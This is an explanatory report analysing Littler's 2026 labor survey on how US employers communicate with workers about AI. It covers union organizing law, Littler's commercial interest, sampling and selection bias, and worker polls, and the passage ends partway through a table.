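# Littler's 2026 labor survey and what US employers tell workers about AI

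## What is Littler's labor survey?

At the end of September 2026, the American law firm Littler published a survey of in-house lawyers, human resources (HR) professionals and business executives. Seventeen percent of respondents reported proactive and consistent communication with employees worried about the consequences of AI. This figure is based on employers' own accounts of themselves. Carolino (2026) reported it on October 2 in *Less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers*, an article for the magazine *Canadian Lawyer*.

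Littler's labor survey is about labor relations, meaning an employer's dealings with its workforce as a group, including unions and workers who might form one. It also covers proactive communication about AI, which means raising AI's likely effects with workers before they ask, or before a decision takes effect. How American workers come to have a union and what Littler does for employers help explain why the survey includes this topic.

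### How American workers come to have a union

Most US workers have no union. The latest official count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), put union membership at 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers in 2025, or 14.7 million people. The rate was 5.9 percent in the private sector and 32.9 percent in the public sector. Including workers who are covered by a union contract but haven't joined, unions represented 11.2 percent. Membership varied widely by industry, at 17.8 percent in utilities, 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, and 0.8 percent in finance.

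In 1983, the first year with comparable data, the overall rate was 20.1 percent. The 2025 figure is slightly less reliable because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting its household survey that October, so the annual averages use the other eleven months. The missing month could obscure the change from 2024, when the rate was 9.9 percent, but it cannot explain a fall by half over four decades.

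The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private-sector workers the right to form or join a union and to bargain collectively over wages, hours and other working conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. Organizing is the effort by workers or a union to win union representation at a workplace. It usually starts with authorization cards, which workers sign to authorize the union to represent them. Once at least 30 percent of the workers have signed, they or the union can petition for a secret-ballot election. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, runs these elections. An employer can also file a petition, or can voluntarily recognize the union without an election if a majority of workers have signed cards.

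A majority of the votes cast decides the election, according to the NLRB. In a group of 100 workers, 30 signatures are enough to ask for a vote, and if 80 people vote, 41 votes win it. The winning union gains the right to collective bargaining, which means negotiating with the employer over pay, hours and working conditions. Either side can accuse the other of breaking the Act by filing an unfair labor practice charge with the Board.

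The Board's interpretation of the Act tends to change when a new president takes office, and employers often complain about this. For a time after President Trump returned to office, the Board also had too few members to decide cases. Littler (2026) noted in early September that the Board had regained its quorum.

Unions won 1,518 of 1,938 elections in 2024, or 78.3 percent, up from 68.6 percent in 2014, according to Bloomberg Law figures that Littler (2025) cited in the report on its first labor survey. Private-sector union membership can still be as low as 5.9 percent because fewer than two thousand elections a year can reach only a small part of the workforce, which the official figures imply is roughly 125 million private-sector wage and salary workers. A typical employer is therefore unlikely to face an election in any given year, but if it does, the union will probably win. An employer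 who wants to avoid a union win has reason to act before anyone files a petition, and Littler sells advice on how to do so.

### A law firm for employers only

Robert Littler and Thomas Coakley founded the firm in 1942 as the first in the San Francisco Bay Area to represent only employers in labor and employment matters, according to Littler's *Our Firm History*. Littler had been the Pacific Coast director of the National War Labor Board, a wartime federal agency for labor disputes, and Coakley had been a deputy attorney general of California. Arthur Mendelson joined two years later, and the firm's full name is still Littler Mendelson. It had 50 lawyers by the end of the 1970s and expanded across the country from the 1990s. It opened its first foreign office, in Caracas, in 2010. It now has more than 1,800 lawyers and describes itself as the largest law practice devoted only to representing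 management.

Much of Littler's work concerns individual employees, such as discrimination claims, dismissals and requests for leave. A group of more than 250 lawyers handles union matters. According to the firm's *Labor Management Relations* page, they negotiate contracts with unions, defend employers before the NLRB and in court, and plan how a company can keep running through a strike. They also train executives and managers, partly through simulated election campaigns, and advise on employee engagement and on what an employer may lawfully tell its staff. Littler says that over two years the group handled about 700 election petitions and more than 2,000 unfair labor practice charges, and advised almost half of the Fortune 100.

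Critics call part of this work "union avoidance". In May 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance*, written with the research group LaborLab, estimated that employers spend roughly $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms for this purpose. The institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, accuses large law firms of using the Board's procedures to create almost endless delay for workers who are trying to organize. It lists Littler first among the firms that have represented employers against the largest organizing efforts of the past decade, at companies such as Amazon, Starbucks and Trader Joe's. OnLabor (2026), a labor law blog, reported from the same research that Littler and five other firms handled 19.1 percent of all NLRB cases in 2024 and earned an estimated $282 million from their labor practices.

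OnLabor also reports that a little over 3,200 election petitions were filed in 2024. If that year was typical, Littler's 700 petitions in two years were about one in nine of those filed nationwide.

Littler disagrees, citing a long line of NLRB and federal court decisions, which it reads as holding that employees make a better-informed choice about a union when the employer can also give them information. The two accounts differ on whether Littler's work is good for workers, but hardly at all on what the work consists of or how much of it the firm does. Littler's clients are employers, and its income depends in part on how seriously employers take the prospect of a union.

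### Why the firm surveys its own market

Littler said its first labor survey was meant to gauge how lawyers, HR professionals and executives were responding to a changed labor relations landscape. It used the answers to argue that employers should prepare for union organizing. In its view, organizing can start quickly and without warning, even in industries that never had unions, and a failed campaign can still lower a company's share price, cause fights with shareholders and damage the brand. A quarter of the employers whose workplaces were not fully unionized had seen some organizing in the previous two years, and the share was 64 percent among those with more than 10,000 employees. Only 9 percent of employers without any unionized staff felt very prepared to respond.

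The preparations listed in that survey closely resemble the services the firm sells. Respondents could tick training for frontline managers (24 percent of non-union employers had done it) or mock organizing drills (2 percent). Employers that already had unions could tick a contingency plan for strikes (44 percent) or hiring outside labor counsel (65 percent, the most common answer). The report's summary page, also by Littler (2025), ends with an offer to help readers with their own legal challenges. The firm can sell its services to employers that lack these preparations, so it gains more from reporting gaps than from reporting that employers are prepared. That doesn't make the answers false, and lawyers who handle hundreds of petitions are well placed to know which preparations matter.

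Communication with workers comes up as part of employee engagement. An employee engagement program is an employer's organized effort to hear from and motivate staff, through means such as surveys, forums and manager training. Littler argued in 2025 that these programs make a union less likely because employees who feel valued and heard have less reason to look for someone else to speak for them. Brooke Niedecken, one of the heads of the firm's labor practice, said that nearly every big union campaign promises workers a voice, but most employees would rather not pay union dues, so an employer can meet the same wish by giving workers a voice itself. She also warned that these programs are often badly run and that they create new risks when employers ask for concerns and then do nothing tangible about them.

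The 2025 report asserts this theory without testing it. Testing it on those data would have been hard, since only 4 percent of respondents said their organizations had no engagement program, leaving very few to compare with the rest. Still, the theory explains why a firm that fights unions asks employers whether they talk to their staff. On this view, a worker who is anxious about AI and hears nothing from management is a potential union supporter, and talking to that worker early is a way to manage a business risk. Talking to workers might also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as fairness or a smoother introduction of new tools, but those are not the survey's main focus.

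Littler (2026) introduces the second report in similar terms. It lists AI, a multigenerational workforce, more aggressive bargaining tactics and work stoppages as problems for employers. It adds that changing regulation and short-term cost pressures make it hard for employers to carry out the engagement efforts that could reduce the risk.

### Two labor surveys, and several others

Littler published the first edition of its labor survey in September 2025, based on 772 responses collected online that June and July. AI was a minor topic. Among employers with no recent organizing, 7 percent thought AI might prompt their workers to consider a union, far fewer than named concerns such as work/life balance. Among employers that had been through an organizing effort, even fewer said that employees had cited AI as a reason. Littler suggested that this might be a blind spot. In the second edition,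 AI became one of the main subjects, alongside engagement programs and managing different generations at work.

In the 2025 survey, 9 percent of employers without unions felt very prepared for organizing. In 2026, Carolino reports, 9 percent of respondents called their organizations "very prepared" to deal with labor and employee relations issues that AI might cause. Because the questions and the groups answering them differ, the matching percentages do not show that readiness stayed the same.

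The labor survey is also separate from Littler's annual employer survey, which is much older and covers employment law as a whole. The firm released the 14th edition of the employer survey on May 6, 2026, with answers from more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals. Littler's *Employers Brace for AI-Driven Workplace Shifts and Rising Risk* (2026) summarizes its results on AI, immigration enforcement, diversity programs, requests for medical leave and the risk of lawsuits. Of the respondents, 84 percent expected changes in AI policy or regulation to affect their business within a year, twice the share in 2025, and 68 percent said they had a formal policy on AI use at work.

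A policy on AI use covers which tools employees may use and what information they may type into them. An employer can have a thorough policy without saying whose job will change, so the 68 percent and 17 percent figures are consistent and do not show a collapse between May and September.

Littler published two other surveys in 2026, neither of which is the source of the 17 percent figure. In the first, from early 2026, Littler (2026) asked more than 300 respondents about the second Trump administration's policies. It was done on behalf of the Workplace Policy Institute, the firm's government relations arm. For the second, published in November, Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and HR leaders in Europe.

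The second labor survey report was on Littler's website by September 29, 2026, and the trade press began covering it on October 2. *Canadian Lawyer* led that day with the figure "less than a fifth" of US employers. The same morning, Colletta (2026), *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready*, reported the 9% figure in the trade publication *HR Executive*, under a headline that mentioned unions but not communication. On October 14, Smith (2026), *Littler Survey*, in the manufacturing magazine *IndustryWeek*, presented the report chiefly as advice to communicate consistently, plan for union activity and address employees' fears about AI.

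## What did employers say about AI and their workers?

Seventeen percent of Littler's 665 respondents, or about 113 people, reported what Carolino calls "proactive and consistent communication" with employees concerned about AI's consequences. Neither Carolino's article nor Littler's online summary of the report gives the exact question or the other possible answers, so the other 83 percent may include employers that talk about AI occasionally or whenever someone asks.

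### The other 83 percent

An employer can meet one of the two conditions in "proactive and consistent" without meeting the other. For example, a warehouse company would be proactive but not consistent if it announced in January that new software would take over part of the dispatchers' work, answered questions for a week and never mentioned it again. A hospital's HR department might consistently answer every question about AI in full but never raise the subject first, so it wouldn't be proactive. A careful respondent at either place would have to choose another answer, even though both employers have communicated with workers about AI.

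For the same reason, the figure doesn't fully support the headline "less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers", which omits the word "consistent". The warehouse company has talked to workers proactively at least once, but it would still be counted in the 83 percent. The share of employers that have ever raised AI with their staff unprompted could be well above a fifth.

Littler's 2025 survey suggests how widely employers that don't choose the top answer can vary. When it asked employers with unionized staff how prepared they were for strikes, walkouts and similar pressure, 18 percent said "very prepared" and 8 percent said not prepared at all, which left about three quarters in between. On a similar question about organizing, 36 percent of employers without unions said they were not prepared at all. The 83 percent could likewise be mostly employers that communicate a little,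 or it could include many that say nothing.

It is also unclear how respondents answered if nobody at their workplace had voiced a concern. Some may have thought they had no one to reassure. Probably few could have said that their workplace used no AI. In Littler's separate employer survey from the spring, only 6 percent of respondents used no AI in any function, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026).

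About 60 respondents, or 9 percent, called their organizations "very prepared" for labor and employee relations issues arising from AI. Colletta's headline said "only 9%" of organizations were ready, which counts anyone who felt fairly well prepared as unready. Respondents saw communication and preparedness as different things. Since 17 percent reported good communication and only 9 percent felt very prepared, at least 8 percent of the sample reported good communication but did not feel very prepared.

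### What employers expected to change

Most respondents to Littler's 2026 survey expected AI to affect jobs. According to Carolino, 67 percent expected it to change job responsibilities, 42 percent expected it to redistribute work across teams, and 30 percent expected fewer entry-level positions. The shares total more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

At least half of the employers surveyed expected AI to change people's jobs but did not report proactive and consistent communication about it. Sixty-seven percent expected changed responsibilities and 17 percent reported such communication, so even if all of the 17 percent also expected changes, 50 percent of the sample would remain. This minimum holds whatever the other answer options were.

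How serious the gap is depends on the kind of change. "Changed job responsibilities" could mean that a paralegal now checks first drafts instead of writing them, or that a claims handler loses most of their duties. Moving work between teams can affect people who never use an AI tool. Fewer entry-level positions would mostly hurt people who do not work for the employer yet, since a firm can halve its graduate intake without dismissing anyone. An announcement to staff would not reach the applicants it never hires. Current employees may still want to know who will do the junior work and whether their own route to promotion has changed.

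### What employers were already doing

The labor survey figures do not show how many employers had acted on their expectations. The employer survey that Littler published in May 2026 is more useful here. In March, Littler asked 303 respondents online whether their organizations had taken certain actions because of the "actual, or anticipated" increase in AI use at work (Littler, 2026).

| Action because of AI | Done | In process | Considering | Not done and unlikely |
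|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess job responsibilities | 22% | 15% | 37% | about 26% |
| Reduce hiring | 14% | 6% | 22% | about 58% |
| Reduce the workforce | 11% | 4% | 22% | 63% |

The 63 percent comes from HR Dive. The other two figures in the last column are what remains after subtracting the first three answers from 100, so they are approximate.

Adding the first two columns gives the totals that Littler emphasizes: 37 percent of employers had reassessed or were reassessing jobs, 20 percent had reduced or were reducing hiring, and 15 percent had cut or were cutting their workforce. HR Dive described the 15 percent as employers that had eliminated headcount or "were planning to". Littler's wording is stronger, since the 4 percent were already "in the process of reductions". An employer with only a plan would fit better among the 22 percent who were considering cuts. Most employers thought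 job cuts unlikely, but 37 percent had made them, were making them or were considering them.

The word "anticipated" also means that an employer that cut ten jobs because software now does the work would give the same answer as one that cut ten jobs because it hopes software soon will. Their workers would need different explanations, since the first group can look at the software and judge the reason for themselves, while the second has to trust management's forecast.

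Large employers had gone further. Twenty-nine percent had already reassessed job responsibilities, 17 percent had reduced hiring and 17 percent had reduced their workforce. Littler suggests that reassessing jobs may be an early stage, likely to lead to changes in hiring, moves into other roles or layoffs. This is a forecast, and the survey did not follow the same employers over time. Some reassessments may lead only to a new job description.

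If the forecast is right, the "considering" column matters most for communication, because these employers still have time to talk to workers before making a change. An employer that has already cut jobs can explain the cuts to the workers who remain, but it is too late for those who left. In March, more than a third of employers were still considering whether to reassess jobs, and more than a fifth were considering workforce cuts.

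The results of the two surveys fit together fairly well. In March, 74 percent of employers had reassessed jobs, were reassessing them or were considering it, which is not far from the 67 percent in September who expected responsibilities to change. The 67 percent does not represent a rise from the 37 percent reported in March, because the 37 percent measures action, the 67 percent measures expectation, and the respondents were different.

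The March figures on job cuts may well be out of date. Littler's *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 28 percent of European employers were cutting jobs because of AI in November, up from 13 percent in the firm's previous survey there. Those employers work under different laws and in different economies, so the American share may not have doubled too, but it has probably changed from 15 percent.

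### Feedback forums that leave out AI

Carolino reports that 96 percent of employers in the labor survey were working on employee engagement. Their programs included employee feedback forums (64 percent), efforts to improve workplace culture (62 percent) and training for managers to identify and address concerns (61 percent). Only 29 percent analyzed metrics to see whether the programs worked.

Many employers must therefore have offered forums without communicating proactively and consistently about AI. If the 64 percent that offered a forum is a share only of employers with engagement efforts, about 61 percent of all respondents offered one. Since 17 percent of respondents reported proactive and consistent communication, at least 44 percent had a forum but did not report this kind of communication.

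An employer can truthfully say that it has a feedback forum and trained managers while its workers still don't know how AI will affect their jobs, because a forum mainly carries information upward. Suppose a call center agent asks at the monthly forum whether the new chatbot will replace the night shift. The supervisor has completed the training and recognizes that the team is anxious, but has been told nothing because the operations department is still discussing the night shift with the vendor. The supervisor thanks the agent and passes the question on, but can't answer it.

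When Littler asked employers in 2025 what their engagement programs included, 66 percent reported engagement surveys, 62 percent reported town halls or leadership forums, and only 40 percent reported employee voice programs, which let employees share opinions, ideas and concerns. A staff survey will not pick up worries about AI unless it includes a question about it, and leaders usually decide what a town hall covers. A voice program makes it easier for workers to raise AI themselves, but answering their questions is not the proactive communication that the 17 percent reported. Large employers were more likely to have each of these, but even among them voice programs (53 percent) were much less common than town halls or leadership forums (78 percent).

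Another explanation is that the people responsible for engagement and those responsible for AI may be working from different plans. According to Carolino, 80 percent of employers with a labor relations strategy included employee engagement in it and 74 percent included training for managers and supervisors, but only 32 percent included an AI strategy. These figures exclude employers with no labor relations strategy, so the share of all employers whose labor relations strategy includes one for AI must be lower. Outdated strategies may be part of the problem, since only 29 percent of employers with a strategy said they had updated it since the beginning of 2025, and AI tools have changed a great deal since then.

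Employers may be less neglectful than the 32 percent figure suggests. Forty-seven percent of the strategies covered business and operational changes that affect the workforce, and an employer could address AI there without a separate AI strategy. A further 42 percent included a communications and media strategy, though that could mean a plan for handling reporters rather than for informing staff. Some of the 83 percent surely give honest answers when workers ask about AI at a forum, which leaves those workers better off than ones who have nowhere to ask.

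### Levine's argument: workplace change, not IT

Jonathan Levine, one of the heads of Littler's labor practice, explained employers' lack of preparation by saying that some mistakenly treat AI as an IT matter when it is "really a workplace change project." His comments appeared in the firm's announcement of the labor survey, which Carolino quotes.

IT projects and workplace change projects differ largely in where the planning starts. In an IT project, a company chooses a product, checks that it is secure, connects it to existing systems and teaches people how to use it. The project is finished when the software works, and the company tells staff about it by sending them login details and a training date. In a workplace change project, the company would first work out whose tasks will change, then consider staffing, supervision and perhaps pay. Workers' questions about their jobs would be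 part of the project, and somebody would have to be responsible for answering them.

The May survey offers some support for Levine's view, since the AI governance measures employers reported were mostly about the tools. Sixty-eight percent of employers had a formal policy on AI use, compared with 38 percent a year earlier, when another 13 percent had guidelines. Fifty-five percent had a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools and uses, and 54 percent restricted what information employees could enter into them. Forty-five percent had an oversight committee, and the same share vetted outside vendors. Training in specific tools (43 percent) was more common than training in the legal, compliance or ethical risks (25 percent). Thirteen percent of employers had taken no governance measures.

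Seventy-nine percent of employers were concerned about AI-related lawsuits over the next year, most often over data privacy (49 percent), discrimination or bias (45 percent) and state or local AI laws (43 percent). Only 15 percent were worried about claims of wrongful termination or workplace displacement, though Littler expects that concern to grow as employers cut staff. For now, the risk of lawsuits gives employers more reason to control what workers enter into chatbots than to tell them how AI will affect their jobs.

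This evidence is weak in one respect, because employers asked about governance will naturally answer with policies and controls. Littler itself made the same division that Levine objects to. In a question about what worried boards and senior leaders, the firm grouped AI integration with cybersecurity under "technology transformation" and put skills gaps and employee engagement under workforce risk.

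People with no interest in unions have also made Levine's point. In *The AI revolution will fail unless we redesign how we work*, an opinion article for *Newsweek*, Zürcher (2026) argued that most companies buy AI tools, run a pilot and wait for productivity gains that never come, because they add AI to workflows that were already broken. One of Zürcher's examples is a partner at a professional services firm who won a contract with an AI-written proposal that neither the partner nor the client had read. The article also cites a McKinsey survey of more than 10,000 senior executives in 15 countries, in which 86 percent of leaders felt that their organizations were not well prepared to use AI in daily operations. Zürcher wants companies to redesign work around what people do best, which goes well beyond telling workers about AI but would be hard to do without talking to them.

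Levine's view also suits the firm's business. In October Littler (2026) announced partnerships with Legora and Epiq, two legal technology and service providers, to help employers with "AI-enabled workforce transformation". Employers have little reason to buy that help if they see AI as only an IT matter.

A more serious problem is that Levine's diagnosis does not fit all the employers who keep quiet. For some, AI may really be just an IT project. A better spam filter doesn't change anyone's job, and about a quarter of employers in March were neither reassessing jobs nor likely to. Another 37 percent had reassessed jobs because of AI or were doing so. These employers had plainly noticed that AI changes work, so if they said little to their staff, mistaking AI for a software upgrade was not the reason.

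## How reliable is the 17 percent figure?

The 17 percent figure is a fair record of what about 113 people told Littler about their own organizations. It is a much weaker guide to what US employers in general do, because the respondents are not a cross-section of employers and "proactive and consistent" leaves a lot to each respondent's judgment.

### Who answered

Carolino reports that 93 percent of the 665 respondents (about 618) were headquartered in the US and 7 percent (about 47) were outside it, at organizations with US operations. If none of those 47 reported proactive and consistent communication, the share among US respondents was 18 percent rather than 17. If all of them did, which is very unlikely, it was 11 percent.

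Carolino gives no survey dates and no breakdown of the respondents by occupation, company size or industry. The nearest guide is Littler's profile of the 772 respondents to its 2025 survey. HR staff made up 58 percent and lawyers 32 percent, and the remaining tenth held other executive or business posts. The largest industries were healthcare (15 percent), manufacturing (12 percent) and retail and hospitality (11 percent). Sixty-three percent worked for organizations with no unionized employees. If the firm kept to its 2025 timetable, people answered the 2026 survey in June and July, a few months before publication.

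The mix of respondents changes a good deal from one Littler survey to the next, so the 2026 respondents may have been quite different. Littler's policy survey (2026) had 306 responses, and its employer survey (2026) had 303.

| Respondents | Labor survey, 2025 | Policy survey, early 2026 | Employer survey, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers, including general counsel | 32% | 53% | 62% |
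| HR, including chief HR officers | 58% | 40% | 34% |
| Employer has more than 10,000 employees | 17% | 34% | 41% |
| Employer has 501 to 10,000 employees | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Employer has 500 or fewer employees | 40% | 23% | 16% |

The 2025 labor survey had by far the most HR staff and the most small employers among its respondents. The 2026 edition probably resembles it more than it resembles the other two, but this is a guess based on a similar number of responses and the same 93 to 7 split between American and foreign respondents.

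### Respondents, employers and workers

Even the 2025 mix is far from that of American business. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million US firms with between one and 499 employees in 2023. From a separate survey, the Census Bureau (2025) put the number of employer firms of all sizes at about 5.9 million in the same year. The two counts come from different sources, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of large firms, but firms with fewer than 500 employees are clearly the overwhelming majority. In Littler's 2025 sample, employers of roughly that size were 40 percent. (Littler counted employees worldwide, so the size bands do not match exactly.)

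Large employers matter more if the question is about workers. *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class, 2025* (Grimoldby, 2025) reports that 96 percent of Oregon firms with payroll employees had fewer than 50 in early 2025, while the other 4 percent employed 61 percent of the workers. Littler's sample leans toward the firms where most people work, so for some purposes it is more useful than a list of typical employers. It still isn't a sample of workers, because an executive at a company of 60 people and one at a company of 60,000 each count once.

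A share of respondents can't be converted into the share of employers that talk to workers about AI, or the share of workers whose employer does, without knowing how communication varies with company size. Suppose one company has 20,000 employees and four others have 50 each. If only the large company talks to its employees about AI, 20 percent of the employers communicate, and 99 percent of the workers have an employer that does. If only the four small companies do, the figures are 80 percent and 1 percent.

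Employer size made a large difference to Littler's results on other subjects. In 2025, 38 percent of all respondents said their organizations had updated their labor relations strategy in the past two years, but among employers with more than 10,000 employees it was 61 percent. The figure for everyone else must have been about 33 percent. If large employers also communicate more about AI, 17 percent is too high for US employers as a whole. But small firms might communicate more, since the owner of a ten-person business can discuss new software with the whole staff at once.

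Littler's respondents have also had more contact with unions than ordinary employers have. In the 2025 survey, 13 percent of those whose workplaces were not fully unionized had faced a petition for a union election in the previous two years. OnLabor's petition count for 2024 implies about 6,400 petitions in two years, or roughly one for every 900 employer firms. By that measure, Littler's respondents were more than a hundred times as likely as the average firm to have faced one. Company size explains much of the difference, since 41 percent of the largest employers in the survey had faced a petition. But an employer that has been through an organizing campaign has probably thought harder than most about what it tells its staff.

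### Sampling error and selection

If the survey's 665 respondents were a random sample, the standard error of the 17 percent figure would be about 1.5 percentage points. This is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share (0.17) and n is the number of respondents (665). The usual 95 percent margin of error is twice the standard error, or about 3 points either way, so the true figure would probably lie between 14 and 20 percent.

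That range accounts only for chance in who was selected, and nothing suggests that Littler chose its respondents at random. The methodology page of the 2025 report mentions no random selection, response rate or weighting. It is safest to treat both editions as non-probability samples, meaning that respondents were not randomly selected from the population, so ordinary margins of error do not apply. By contrast, the Census Bureau describes the data from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, published every two weeks, as nationally representative and breaks them down by firm size.

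Selection bias is a larger risk in Littler's survey, because employers that communicate well may be more or less willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about labor relations. Suppose 2 percent of employers that communicate well respond, compared with 1 percent of the others. The 113 respondents that communicate well would then represent 5,650 employers, and the other 552 would represent 55,200. The true share would be 5,650 out of 60,850, or about 9 percent. If the response rates were reversed, it would be about 29 percent.

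The general formula is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.83k), where k is how many times as likely a communicating employer is to respond.

| Communicating employers' likelihood of responding, compared with others | True share |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 6% |
| Twice as likely | 9% |
| Equally likely | 17% |
| Half as likely | 29% |
| One third as likely | 38% |

More responses would not help if respondents were chosen in the same way. With 6,650 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to about 1 point, but every row of the table would stay the same.

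The sample could plausibly be skewed in either direction. An employer with an active HR department is more likely to be on a law firm's mailing list, to have someone with time for a survey, and to have a plan for talking about AI. But people often answer surveys on subjects that worry them, and a company that has already decided how to talk to its staff about AI may be less interested in a labor lawyer's report.

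The claim that most employers fall short of "proactive and consistent" communication is more reliable than the 17 percent figure itself. The true share could be as high as half only if employers who communicate this way were about a fifth as likely to respond as others. That seems unlikely among mid-sized and large employers with their own lawyers or HR staff, but it is harder to rule out among all 5.9 million firms because Littler's respondents were so unusual in their experience with unions.

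### What a respondent could know

All of this assumes that the 113 respondents were right about their own organizations. Neither "proactive" nor "consistent" has an agreed threshold. If two companies each hold a staff meeting on AI every six months, one HR director might call that consistent and the other barely adequate. "Consistent" could also mean either regular over time or the same at every site. A retailer that briefs its head office staff monthly but never briefs its warehouse staff would be consistent only in the first sense.

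The reliability of the figure also depends on the format of the question. Littler's 2025 questionnaire included both scales, on which respondents picked one level, and lists, on which they selected all the answers that applied. A low figure from a list would be weaker evidence that employers are silent, because a respondent might have left a box unticked only out of haste, whereas someone who did not choose the top answer on a scale must have thought a lower one fitted better.

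Many respondents also worked in roles where they could easily miss what workers are told. A lawyer at headquarters may know about the company-wide memo on AI because it needed legal review, but not know what supervisors at a plant in Ohio tell the night shift. The 2025 edition shows that answers can depend heavily on the respondent's role. Lawyers were more likely than HR staff to say that their organizations had a contingency plan (51 percent against 38), a plan to reduce labor relations risk (42 against 27) and analyses to help with bargaining (39 against 28).

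Littler suggested that the two departments may not be aligned. The lawyers may also have worked for better-prepared employers, since the survey did not pair a lawyer and an HR manager from the same company. Either way, a sample with more lawyers would have produced higher figures. On communication, however, HR managers might report higher figures than lawyers, because HR departments usually do the communicating.

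Littler has questioned how much its respondents know about their own workplaces. In 2025, 85 percent of respondents without unionized staff said that fewer than 30 percent of their employees would sign a union card. The firm cited other surveys and suggested that these respondents might be underestimating their workers' interest. It also warned that its figures on organizers' use of mass messages and social media covered only what respondents had witnessed. If managers can miss a union campaign in their own workplace, they can also misjudge whether a message about AI got through to workers.

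### Flattery and candor

Respondents have some reason to make their employers look good. A head of HR who calls the employer's communication about AI "proactive and consistent" is complimenting their own work, and chief HR or people officers alone were a quarter of the 2025 sample. If a quarter of the 113 people who reported such communication in 2026 were being generous, the figure should be about 13 percent instead of 17. Workers' own reports are the obvious cross-check, because workers can say whether they heard anything.

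But managers may well be frank with a law firm on their side. They have less to fear from Littler than from a union or a newspaper, and their 2025 answers were often unflattering. A third of respondents without unionized staff said their organizations had done nothing to prevent or reduce the risk of union activity. One wrote that many of their mid-level managers "were promoted too early" and lacked the professionalism to handle employees' concerns. Respondents can even have an incentive to make things sound worse than they are, since an in-house lawyer who wants a bigger budget for labor matters gains little by reporting that everything is under control.

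The appeal of giving a flattering answer may have raised the 17 percent figure somewhat, but it cannot have been overwhelming, since 83 percent of respondents did not give that answer. It can hardly explain why the figure is so low.

### Littler's interest in a gap

Littler's commercial interest in finding employers unprepared is more likely to have affected which questions it asked and how it presented the answers than how it counted them. In its 2025 survey, 36 percent of employers without unionized staff said they were not prepared at all for organizing, 54 percent felt somewhat or moderately prepared, and 9 percent felt very prepared. The report's summary gives the first figure as "nearly 40%" and includes the 9 percent, but leaves out the 54 percent.

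The 17 percent figure may have come about in a similar way, with the best answer in the headlines and the middling ones only in the full report. The press has tended to repeat this framing. The summary of Colletta's article refers to a significant "readiness gap", a phrase similar to the "preparedness gaps" in a Littler heading from the year before.

Littler also publishes results that don't help its case, which a firm willing to invent or suppress numbers would have changed or left out first. The 2025 report acknowledged that union organizing had slowed in the first half of that year. Littler also reported that only 24 percent of respondents agreed that the arrival of Generation Z employees had increased interest in union representation.

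### Why two editions do not make a trend

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions of the survey would be misleading. The reported share of employers with an updated labor relations strategy was 38 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, but this difference is not good evidence that employers became less active just as AI was changing work faster.

However, the 38 percent is a share of all respondents, while Carolino gives the 29 percent as a share of those whose organizations had a strategy. If seven in ten respondents worked for organizations that had one in 2026, 29 percent of them would be only 20 percent of the whole sample, and the apparent drop would be twice as large.

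The 2025 and 2026 questions also cover different periods. The 2025 question covered the previous two years, back to the middle of 2023. The 2026 question covered only the time since the beginning of 2025, less than 21 months before the report came out, so employers had less time to make an update. The periods overlap, so a company that revised its strategy in March 2025 could count in both editions.

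A change in the mix of employers could have as large an effect as either. At the 2025 rates of 61 percent for the largest employers and about 33 percent for the rest, a sample with the size mix of Littler's March 2026 employer survey would have produced a figure of 45 percent instead of 38. Without the size mix of the 2026 labor survey, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the editions comes from a change in the employer mix.

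The 2025 report has no counterpart to the 17 percent figure, so the figure cannot show whether employers were telling workers more or less about AI than a year earlier. Littler could begin to measure a trend only by asking a similar group of people the same question in a third edition.

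## What do workers fear, and what have employers told them?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, but only about a quarter of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. About a quarter of workers say their organization has communicated a clear plan for AI, and more than half say their employer has never consulted them about the AI tools in their work. These answers are reasonably consistent with what employers told Littler, although the questions were different.

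### What Jobs for the Future found

Jobs for the Future (JFF), a nonprofit that works on training and careers, asked workers what they thought of AI and what their employers had done about it. The research firm AudienceNet surveyed 3,020 people aged 16 and over between November 28 and December 8, 2025, according to JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), published in March. JFF deliberately included extra women, people of color, people without a four-year degree and people with a record of arrest, conviction or incarceration, then weighted the answers to match Census figures. Its account of the method doesn't mention random selection, so, as with Littler's survey, an ordinary margin of error may not apply.

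Forty-four percent of respondents said AI was doing more harm than good to people's ability to find jobs, build wealth and secure their quality of life, while 38 percent said it was doing more good. A year earlier, more respondents had chosen good (45 percent) than harm (41 percent), according to JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026).

The harms respondents named most often were security risks (47 percent), overreliance on AI or loss of human control (46 percent), privacy (45 percent), and job displacement or changes to wages and work (45 percent). These differences are too small to rank the worries. The last option also combines several fears, since a copywriter who expects to lose her job and a nurse who expects to keep his on worse terms would both choose it.

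### Fewer jobs in the country, or the loss of one's own

Polls about the whole country produce much higher figures than polls about people's own jobs. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University asked adults a similar question about a shorter period (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

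The largest survey about workers' own jobs is Gallup's poll of 23,717 employees, conducted February 4 to 19, 2026, and described in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) uses four rounds of Gallup's workforce surveys from 2023 to early 2026. The most recent figure, from September, is in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

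| Expectation or worry | Who answered | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | Adults | 79% | Gallup |
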